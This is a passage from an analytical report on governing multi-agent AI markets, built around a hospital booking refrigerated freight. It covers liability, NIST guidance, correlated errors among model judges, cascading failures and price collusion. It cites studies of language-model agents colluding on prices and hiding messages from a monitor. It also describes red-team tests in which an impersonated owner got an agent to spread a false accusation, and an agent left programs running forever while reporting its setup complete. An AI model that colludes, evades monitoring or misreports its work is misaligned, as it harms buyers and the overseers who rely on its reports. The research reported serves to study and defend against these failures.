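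Rules that don't contradict each other can still prevent bookings. If the hospital requires a person to approve any purchase above $500, and Coldhaul's offers expire after 60 seconds, every offer above that price could expire before anyone approves it.

Access-control software can resolve conflicts between rules inside one organisation. With XACML, a standard language for access rules, an administrator can choose to have any refusal override any permission, or to apply only the first applicable rule. No administrator has authority over both the hospital and Coldhaul, so they have to agree on a method before their agents start trading.

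Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could negotiate some rules themselves, such as how to handle confidential information. This is sensible if each principal has already set the range of acceptable terms. Without such limits, a purchasing agent told to get a truck by Thursday may accept any interpretation of the rules that lets it meet the deadline.

### Who pays when a chain of agents causes harm

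Suppose Coldhaul's agent passes the job to a subcontractor's agent, which sends a truck with a broken refrigeration unit. Under current law, AI agents cannot owe damages, so the hospital has to claim against a company. Courts mostly apply the ordinary rules of contract, negligence and product liability, and they have decided few cases about AI agents.

The hospital would normally claim from Coldhaul under their contract, and Coldhaul would then claim from the subcontractor. On international road journeys in Europe, the CMR convention makes a carrier as responsible for its subcontractors' work as for its own, but usually limits compensation by the weight of the goods. A company can't easily blame its own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for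 its own actions. New EU rules extend strict liability for defects to software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only private individuals can claim under these rules, so the hospital could not use them for a spoiled delivery.

These rules work poorly when nobody can establish which agent caused the failure or when the company at fault has no money. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility for each kind of harm to whoever can best prevent it. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs. The platform where the agent operates would be responsible for weak basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. Providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond.

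A user can't reasonably be expected to audit every subcontractor's agent in a long chain, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. In practice, the agent's operator would have to accept the liability. If Coldhaul's subcontractor fails in 9% of bookings and each failure costs $400, accepting liability costs Coldhaul an average of $36 per booking. If each failure costs $40,000, the average rises to $3,600, and Coldhaul's agent would probably do better to stop and ask. The hospital's protection still depends on Coldhaul having enough money or insurance to pay.

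### Four ways to set the rules

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Strongest sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform rules | The company that runs the platform | Exclusion from the platform | The company may favour itself |
| Federated agreement | The member organisations | Expulsion and contract claims | Members must agree on every change |
| Market mechanisms | Insurers, deposit holders and their customers | Loss of a deposit or of cover | Prices can ignore harm to outsiders |
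| Public regulation | Legislators and regulators | Fines, bans and court orders | Slow, and limited by borders |

Platforms can act quickly because they already control access to their customers. Chan and colleagues expect platforms to be crucial to spreading identity checks for agents. They argue that customers may use a service more if they know a person is ultimately responsible, as with identity checks on ride-sharing drivers.

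A federated agreement suits companies that want to work together without giving one of them control. The IETF's planned standard for finding a known partner's agents is designed for companies that already have such a relationship. NIST supports industry-led standards and open protocols that these agreements can build on. Members may be lenient with one another, though, and the agreement does not bind outsiders.

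In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that very general abilities might first emerge from groups of more limited agents, so it is not enough to make each agent safe on its own. They propose "sandbox economies", in which agents trade under market rules behind a partly or completely closed boundary, with audits, reputation management and strong oversight.

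Insurance could make a market reward reliability. If an insurer can assess carriers, it has to charge at least $8 to cover a $400 booking with a carrier that fails 2% of the time, and at least $36 with one that fails 9% of the time. The less reliable carrier then has to raise its price, so no ban is needed. If the insurer can't tell the two carriers apart and each has half the bookings, it has to charge both at least $22. The more reliable carrier then has a reason to go without insurance, which would leave the insurer covering only the less reliable one.

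Only public regulation can bind operators who have never agreed to any rules. It can also protect people outside the transaction, such as a patient whose data a freight agent leaks. Chan and colleagues think governments will probably have to intervene somewhat to hold companies accountable for incidents, because companies have reason to fear bad publicity from reporting them. Their model for government support of rollbacks is a US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments. Regulation can work alongside the other arrangements, for example by requiring an exchange's members to carry insurance.

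### NIST's initiative

On 17 February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme of industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In this programme, NIST mainly brings companies together and publishes guidance. The guidance described below is not binding.

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), after a consultation paper on identity and authorisation received more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update, the principles say each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST admits that current technology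 can't yet meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI. The ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, keeping evidence, and notifying the government and affected parties. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The document defines a control incident as a significant breach that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A freight agent that follows planted text would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the harm to the hospital were the same.

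MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to responding to cyberattacks and may add a section on harm from malfunction and misuse. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents could fail faster than people can respond.

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance's key practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so a victim can't make an operator follow them. The hospital should therefore keep its own log of what outside agents do on its systems, so it doesn't have to wait for Coldhaul to investigate and report.

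### Enforced rules compared with written instructions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcement changes how language-model agents behave. In each of many rounds, two simulated firms, each run by a model, chose how much to produce of the same two goods. The price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good.

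The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a written ban. In the third, ordinary code checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and applied published sanctions. The code first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend the firm from the market for several rounds. A firm that competed again could earn credits that reduced its penalties, and every firm received a notice of its status each round.

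Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured each market's concentration by summing the squares of the firms' shares. An equal split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a monopoly gives 1. They also measured how far each firm specialised in one good. They compared both measures with the result expected under competition and gave each run a collusion score from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Average over 90 runs | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
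|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement had a large effect, lowering the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and by 1.21 compared with the written ban. It lowered the score in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. The written ban had inconsistent effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

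Like the hospital's random checks on carriers, the sanctions rely on the principle that cheating doesn't pay if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is at least as large as the gain. But the published penalties alone did not deter the firms. The code took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, or nearly five per run. The firms seem to have changed their behaviour mostly after the code had penalised them.

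The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. The code that detected collusion used the same measures of concentration and specialisation as the final score, so a firm that learned to stay below the thresholds would also have received a better score. Firms in the enforced condition also received a notice every round, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines. Suspension is also hard to test in a market with two firms, because suspending one leaves the other with a monopoly, and the code suspended a firm only 12 times.

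The experiment still gives good reason not to rely on written instructions alone. Wibowo and Polyzos describe another way instructions can fail. An attacker holds a long, harmless conversation with an agent until its safety instructions no longer fit in the text the model can read at once, then makes the harmful request. A spending limit in the payment service would still apply after such an attack. The simulated market of Lei and colleagues also supports enforcement, since counterfeit sales fell by more than two-thirds when sellers could back their claims with deposits. But the rules in both simulations concerned facts the market could verify. An exchange would find it much harder to fine a freight agent for giving misleading advice.

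### Gatekeepers, outdated rules and trade elsewhere

Whoever controls admission to the exchange can use it against competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could refuse to recognise rivals' IDs or certificates, much as a restaurant can't transfer its Yelp profile to Google. This objection is strongest when the company that runs the exchange also runs a carrier. *Delegation Rights* would make platforms liable for arbitrarily excluding certified agents and for failing to give logged reasons. Logged reasons would make abuse easier to prove, but a small carrier would also need an independent body to hear its appeal. Even then, the carrier might go out of business before getting a decision.

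Rules can also become outdated. The MCP maintainers released a new version of their protocol between February, when NIST opened its initiative, and October, when it published its identity principles. Rules about outcomes, such as a spending limit or a temperature range, last longer than rules about a particular technology. A technical standard is also hard to replace once everybody uses it. Chan and colleagues cite the system that directs traffic between internet providers, which has no built-in way to verify the routes that providers announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it offline worldwide, but providers have been slow to adopt a secure version of the system. The exchange can make its own rules easier to change by publishing each version as a dated file, so that everyone can see which rules applied to a booking.

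Strict admission may also drive trade off the exchange. Suppose carriers on the exchange fail in 2% of bookings and those outside fail in 9%. An unchecked $400 booking on the exchange then costs the hospital $8 on average, and a checked one outside costs $23.60, so a carrier's membership saves the hospital up to $15.60 per booking. The cost of admission falls hardest on small carriers. If admission costs $2,000 a year, it adds $40 to each booking for a carrier with 50 bookings. Because that is more than $15.60, the carrier's customers would do better to book outside the exchange, where nobody enforces logging or pays for harm to third parties.

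Lower requirements for low-risk work would reduce this problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents may have to pass tests in a closed environment before working in higher-risk sectors, but perhaps not in low-risk ones. The exchange could apply this idea within freight by admitting a two-truck firm to $400 bookings after an identity check and a small deposit, and requiring test results and full insurance only for loads worth $40,000.

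## How errors and overload spread between agents

The exchange's rules apply to one booking or one carrier at a time. The exchange can still fail even when every member obeys them and no operator intends harm, for instance if forty purchasing agents misread the same customs notice, or if they all call the same booking API after a storm closes a motorway.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose the exchange asks ten language models whether a carrier's insurance covers frozen goods, and goes with the majority. This works well if the models make mistakes on different questions. If they tend to be wrong on the same questions, the ten votes contain much less information than they seem to. The correction used earlier for bookings that shared a truck shows how much less. For *N* judges whose errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the effective number of independent judges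 is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all the judges are wrong on the same questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging *N* of them divides the variance by *N*. Correlated errors cancel less, which makes the variance of the average 1 + (*N* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. With *r* = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to only 1.98, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

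Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models that judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured it for ten open models that chose the better of two answers.

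| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and a third of the pairs were those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But the nine models were equivalent to only about two independent judges on a different task as well, and the corresponding figures for human annotators were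 4.0 to 5.8.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this agreement rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering mostly ten-option questions, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% at random. These rates aren't correlations, so they can't be used in the formula.

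Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Models with different brand names are not necessarily independent either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

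### When one agent checks another

Shared errors make a checker less useful than its own accuracy suggests. Suppose the freight agent gets 10% of bookings wrong, and a second model reviewing them also makes mistakes 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses one failure in ten. If their errors have correlation *r* and both have error rate *p*, it misses a share

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

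With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, that comes to 45%. A $20 review of a $400 booking would then save the hospital $2 on average, compared with $16 if the errors were independent. The correlation may be quite different for freight bookings, so the hospital would need to measure it on its own past failures.

A model used as a judge also favours answers like its own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Judges underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that they would not have given.

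Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. With correlations that high, any number of judges is equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges within a family and 2.9 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The benefit of adding judges also shrinks quickly. Kohli's first five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and the other four added only 0.22.

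Two or three dissimilar reviewers are therefore a better choice than nine similar ones. To check that a delivery stayed cold, a temperature logger is better still, because it doesn't make the same mistakes as a language model.

### A false claim that seems confirmed

A single error can also spread because agents repeat it:

1. A clinic's agent misreads an inspection list and reports that Coldhaul's trucks failed.
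2. The agents of two other hospitals read the report and repeat it in their own words, without naming the clinic.
3. The purchasing agent finds three reports from three organisations, drops Coldhaul and publishes a warning of its own.
4. The clinic's agent looks again, finds that three organisations now agree with it, and becomes more confident.

Suppose the odds that a carrier has failed inspection are 1 to 50, and that a report of failure is five times as likely for a carrier that failed as for one that passed. One report raises the probability of failure from 2% to 9%. Three independent reports would raise it to 71%, but three copies of one report should leave it at 9%.

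The remedy is provenance tracking, in which every claim carries a record of the original observation and of each agent that passed it on. The purchasing agent can then count original observations instead of reports. Ordinary code should attach the record, because a language model may drop it when summarising. The record must also include the document or account behind the observation, since two agents can honestly report separate checks of the same bad source.

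In a two-week test described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers tried to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, a group chat and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher emailed two of the agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but they confirmed their decision by asking the chat account that the email said was stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. If the account really had been stolen, both would have been wrong. A record of the decision would have to include the chat account to show that the two agents' confirmations came from a single source.

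In a later test, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and told the agent to spread a false accusation against an invented person. The agent emailed its whole contact list, and several participants asked about the message within minutes. The test shows how quickly a claim can spread, but only people responded, so it doesn't show whether other agents would have believed the claim.

Blocking all such messages would also block useful warnings. During the exercise, one agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and the second agent said it would stop complying.

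### Many agents at one service

Suppose a storm leaves 100 purchasing agents looking for trucks at the same moment. Five equally good booking APIs can each handle 40 requests a minute, or 200 in total. But the agents run on similar models and read the same descriptions, so they all call the same API, which turns 60 of them away. Those 60 then all try the same second API, which turns away 20 of them.

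Anthropic's August 2026 experiments suggest that similar agents behave this way. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their copy of the code. In another experiment, agents had to think of something impressive to build, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could communicate with one another.

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the requests had been orderly, so it's unclear how much work the flood of requests displaced. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have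 different histories and run on different companies' models.

Randomised choice prevents the pile-up in the storm example. If each agent picks one of the five APIs at random, each API receives 20 requests on average and almost certainly no more than 40. The random number should come from ordinary code, because a language model told to "pick any" may pick the same API as its copies. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no population of models it tested stayed as spread out as a standard theory assumes.

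Choosing at random costs money when candidates differ in expected value. The three transport options compared earlier had expected values of $97, $87 and $84, so choosing evenly among them would cost the hospital an average of $7.67 per booking compared with always choosing the best. The purchasing agent should randomise only among candidates whose expected values are close.

Publishing each API's current load can cause a new rush to whichever API looks idle. A common compromise in computer networks is for each caller to pick two servers at random and use the less busy one.

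Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using a service. It says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

When models make similar choices, the same candidates can also be rejected repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job. But if one buyer's model misjudges a small carrier, most other buyers could reject it too.

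### Retries and endless exchanges

Retries can make an overloaded service slower still. Suppose the purchasing agent calls the freight agent, which calls a subcontractor's agent, which calls a booking API. If each of the three callers makes up to four attempts, one request from the hospital can become 4³, or 64, calls to an API that is already overloaded. The extra calls slow the API further, so more requests time out and trigger more retries. The overload can then outlast the storm that started it. Letting only one of the three callers retry reduces the maximum from 64 calls to four.

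| Control | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The service accepts a fixed number of requests per caller in a given time | Many callers that each stay within the limit |
| Increasing delay | The caller waits longer after each failure and adds a random amount | Callers that ignore the rule |
| Circuit breaker | After several failures, the caller stops for a while, then sends one test request | A rush by all callers to the same alternative |
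| Spending cap | Work stops when the task has used up its budget | Waste below the cap |

At 30 requests a second, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's run amount to 80,000 seconds of polling. A limit of one request every ten seconds would have cut the total to 8,000 requests. The service should apply the limit to operators as well as agents, since an operator could otherwise register a thousand agents and get a thousand times the allowance.

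Circuit breakers need some randomness too. If 100 agents all stop calling an API after three failures and all test it again exactly a minute later, the API gets 100 calls at once.

Agents can also exhaust resources when nothing has failed. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages and to end every answer with a question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is only about the length of a short novel, but neither agent had a reason to stop. Other attempts to create a loop had mixed results. An agent asked to watch some files until they stopped changing finished after about three minutes. In a similar task where each check altered the file, the agent started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.

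A message counter would end such exchanges. Data packets on the internet carry a number that each router reduces by one, and a router discards any packet whose number reaches zero. A conversation between agents could likewise start with a limit of, say, 50 messages, after which a person has to renew the limit.

It is harder to detect a runaway exchange by watching it. Before the deliberate test, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in a loop with another, but a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages.

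A spending cap has to leave room for normal work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that, in the company's tests, groups of agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The cap should also cover the whole job. If each agent may spend $2 and start three helpers, a job with three levels of helpers can involve 40 agents and cost $80. A shared running total, like the one the payment service keeps for delegation tokens, would limit the cost to $2.

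### Observations and inferences in *Agents of Chaos*

| What the researchers observed | What they infer |
|---|---|
| Two agents supported each other's judgement from one shared source | Agreement between agents can create false confidence |
| One agent gave another a link to rules that an outsider could still edit, without instructions to do so | Channels that spread useful knowledge also spread unsafe practices |
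| Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days | Outsiders could use such exchanges to consume an owner's resources |
| About ten emails with 10 MB attachments stopped a mail server from working, and the agent didn't warn its owner | Agents don't recognise their own resource limits |

The observations show that these failures can happen, but not how often, and Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates. People started most of the agents' actions, the software was at an early stage, and the researchers did not record every failed attack.

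It is plausible that individual failures compound when agents interact, but the evidence is mainly a few exchanges between pairs of agents. The claim that every attempt to create a loop used a disproportionate amount of computing also fits poorly with the case of the agent that finished in three minutes.

### Where diversity adds failures

Agents that differ from one another share fewer errors but misunderstand one another more. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent taught another to download research papers. Its instructions relied on a web browser that the second agent's machine didn't have, and the website blocked the second agent's first attempts as automated traffic. The two agents found a working address by trial and error.

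That failure was easy to notice, but a difference in conventions can go undetected. A booking for 03/04 may mean 3 April to one agent and 4 March to another. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust data in imperial units and another's read them as metric.

If ten operators each used their own format, the exchange would need translations for 45 pairs, compared with ten translations if there were one common format. The exchange should therefore standardise dates, units and messages, while using different models to judge disputed claims. Requiring everyone to run the same software would bring back correlated failures, such as the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

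Diversity can also make a panel worse if the added judges are weak. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and the exchange adds two independent judges that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right only 86.8% of the time. Giving the best judge more weight would solve this if the exchange knows which judge is best. Weighting helps much less with shared errors. In Kohli's tests, established methods of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use the correct answers.

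### The Fraunhofer taxonomy

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a report for the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, sorts 17 patterns of failure into seven categories. Six of the patterns come from published studies. The other 11 come from illustrative examples or from two constructed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare benefits.

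| Category | Patterns drawn from published studies | Patterns from examples or scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Too little communication; oversensitivity to changes in behaviour | Uncontrollable communication |
| Start-up | None | Early errors that spread |
| Long run | Strong coupling | Declining quality; herding; individually rational adaptation that reinforces a bad pattern |
| Exit | None | Distrust that leads agents to leave |
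| Coalitions | Control by a small group | Echo chambers; tacit collusion |
| Shared resources | Mismanagement | Discriminatory allocation |
| Complexity | Unsafe systems made of safe agents | Unpredictable evolution; chaotic behaviour |

Even the six patterns from published studies have uneven support. The evidence for mismanagement is fairly direct. In a simulation with 15 language models, groups of agents had to share a resource without exhausting it, and even the best model's groups survived less than 54% of the time. The evidence for control by a small group comes from an experiment in which agents running on the same model developed shared names for things. Once a minority using a different name reached a critical size, the whole population switched to it. The harm is an inference that a group could use the same effect to spread something more damaging. Strong coupling, in which agents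 rely on one another so closely that errors spread, is partly an inference from research on how social norms form.

The scenarios also draw on real events, but extend them to networks of agents that don't yet exist. Herding is well documented in financial markets, and the welfare scenario builds on SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that the government used only in poor neighbourhoods. Declining quality, one of the illustrative examples, has more direct evidence. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* explains it as a loss of information quality when agents adapt to or train on one another's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained mainly on earlier models' output got worse over successive generations, an effect known as model collapse. The experiments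 did not cover agents that only read one another's output.

Darius and colleagues say their list is incomplete and leave prevention to later work. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist for the exchange's designers than as a guide to which failures are most likely.

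## How collusion and conflict arise between agents

Shared errors and overload can do damage even when all the agents want the same thing. Other failures depend on what the agents want and on whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses these two factors to distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

| Failure | What happens | Example in freight |
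|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two agents of one hospital each book a truck for the same load |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that would help some and harm none | Every hospital reserves five trucks and later cancels four, so others find none free |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where others need them not to | Two carriers both keep their prices high |

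Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained to pull over to the right, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. A short message about which side to use would have solved the problem. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable.

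Better discovery and stronger trust can make collusion easier because they also help sellers cooperate with one another. A carrier can use a directory to find its rivals and read their prices. It can use verified identities to tell which rival cut prices, and a shared record to see which rivals keep their promises. Two carriers could enforce a price agreement by each putting down a deposit that it loses if it charges less than the agreed price.

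### When high prices pay more than undercutting

Suppose Coldhaul and one rival are the only carriers on a route with 100 refrigerated bookings a week. Each journey costs them $150. If both charge $200, they split the bookings and each earns $2,500 a week. If Coldhaul cuts its price to $195, it gets all 100 bookings and earns $4,500. The rival then starts a price war, and from the next week both charge $160 and earn $500 each.

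Let *C* be the weekly profit from keeping prices high, *D* the profit in the week of undercutting, and *N* the profit during the price war. Let *δ* be what a dollar next week is worth to the carrier compared with a dollar now. Keeping prices high for good is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*), while undercutting is worth *D* + *δN*/(1 − *δ*). High prices pay at least as much when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*) = (4,500 − 2,500) / (4,500 − 500) = 0.5

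If *δ* is 0.9, keeping prices high is worth $25,000 to Coldhaul and undercutting only $9,000. If *δ* is 0.3, undercutting is worth more, about $4,710 compared with $3,570. Most firms value next week's profit almost as much as this week's, so impatience alone rarely prevents collusion. The number of rivals and how quickly they notice a price cut matter more. If a cut goes unnoticed for *k* weeks, *δ*ᵏ has to reach the threshold instead of *δ*.

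| Carriers on the route | Weeks before rivals respond | Lowest *δ* at which high prices pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |

Discovery can therefore raise or lower prices. A directory that helps the hospital find ten carriers makes collusion harder, while one that shows every carrier its rivals' current prices makes it easier. The condition shows only that high prices can last. Two carriers that always charge the lower price of $160 also have no reason to change, so something must first lead them to the higher one.

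### Pricing experiments with language models

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments included a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would destroy everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

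Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone does not prove it, because identical sellers competing fiercely would also charge the same price. The markup over wholesale cost matters more, but Anthropic's account doesn't include it.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) measured this difference in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and it could communicate only through its prices. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would have charged 1.92.

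The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that profit was the goal. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The version that encouraged experiments led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, well above the competitive level. The profit-focused version led to even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. In a repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the same profit-focused instructions led to an average price of 1.79.

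The agents' notes suggest one reason. When an agent mentioned a price war in its notes, it nearly always meant to avoid one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its next price rose by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the monopolist's margin of 0.92. Replacing the notes also erased everything else the agent had written, which may itself have affected the price.

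The agents punished price cuts only mildly. In this market, the condition for high prices gives a threshold of about 0.39. Under the study's demand formula, an agent whose rival charged the monopoly price could raise its profit for one round from 33.75 to about 41 by undercutting, and a lasting price war would then reduce it to 22.29. But with the profit-focused instructions, an agent lowered its next price by only about 0.01 for each 0.10 that its rival cut. If agents responded to large cuts in the same proportion, one round of undercutting would gain about 7 and cost less than 3 later. The agents may therefore have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would not have started, or because they explored too little to find out whether undercutting was profitable.

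Instructions to care less about the future didn't help either. In theory, they should lower *δ* and make undercutting more attractive. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future.

### Explicit agreement and silent matching

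Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. Anthropic's agents with a private channel colluded explicitly, and those of Fish and colleagues reached high prices tacitly. Buyers pay too much in both cases, but the law treats the two differently. Most countries ban price-fixing agreements between competitors, while a seller that independently decides to match a rival's high price usually breaks no law.

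Sellers can also collude by dividing the market, as simulated firms did in the *Institutional AI* test of sanctions. Language-model agents that sold several goods did the same in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

Explicit agreement is easier to catch because it may leave messages in a log. The exchange could search the log for carriers discussing prices, but it might miss a hidden message. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which one model hid information in ordinary-looking text for another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 passed the information undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Success rates rose when the sender and recipient shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked.

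Tacit collusion may leave no messages to find. Reading an agent's instructions would not reveal it either, since those used by Fish and colleagues looked harmless. Asking the model would not help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not help a seller collude, although it ran on GPT-4, the model that set high prices in their experiment. An official at the US Department of Justice said in 2026 that "The model did it" would not count as compliance with competition law.

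The exchange can make tacit collusion harder by keeping quotes private, because a carrier that cuts its price may then win bookings for weeks before its rivals find out. But it also has to keep the results private. Fish and colleagues tested auctions in which two agents submitted sealed bids for an item worth the same to both, so the seller should have received nearly its full value. After each round, both agents learned what bid would have won. Each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed that low bids leave more profit, compared with 0.6% when they stressed that high bids win more auctions.

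### Evidence from real markets

These simulations may exaggerate the danger. They usually have few sellers and no newcomers, and each seller immediately sees its rivals' prices. Buyers don't negotiate, wait or look elsewhere. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different instructions. In this last test, the agent told about the benefits of lower prices earned more than its rival. A carrier could therefore gain by choosing a more aggressive agent, which would tend to push high prices down. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested games of only one length.

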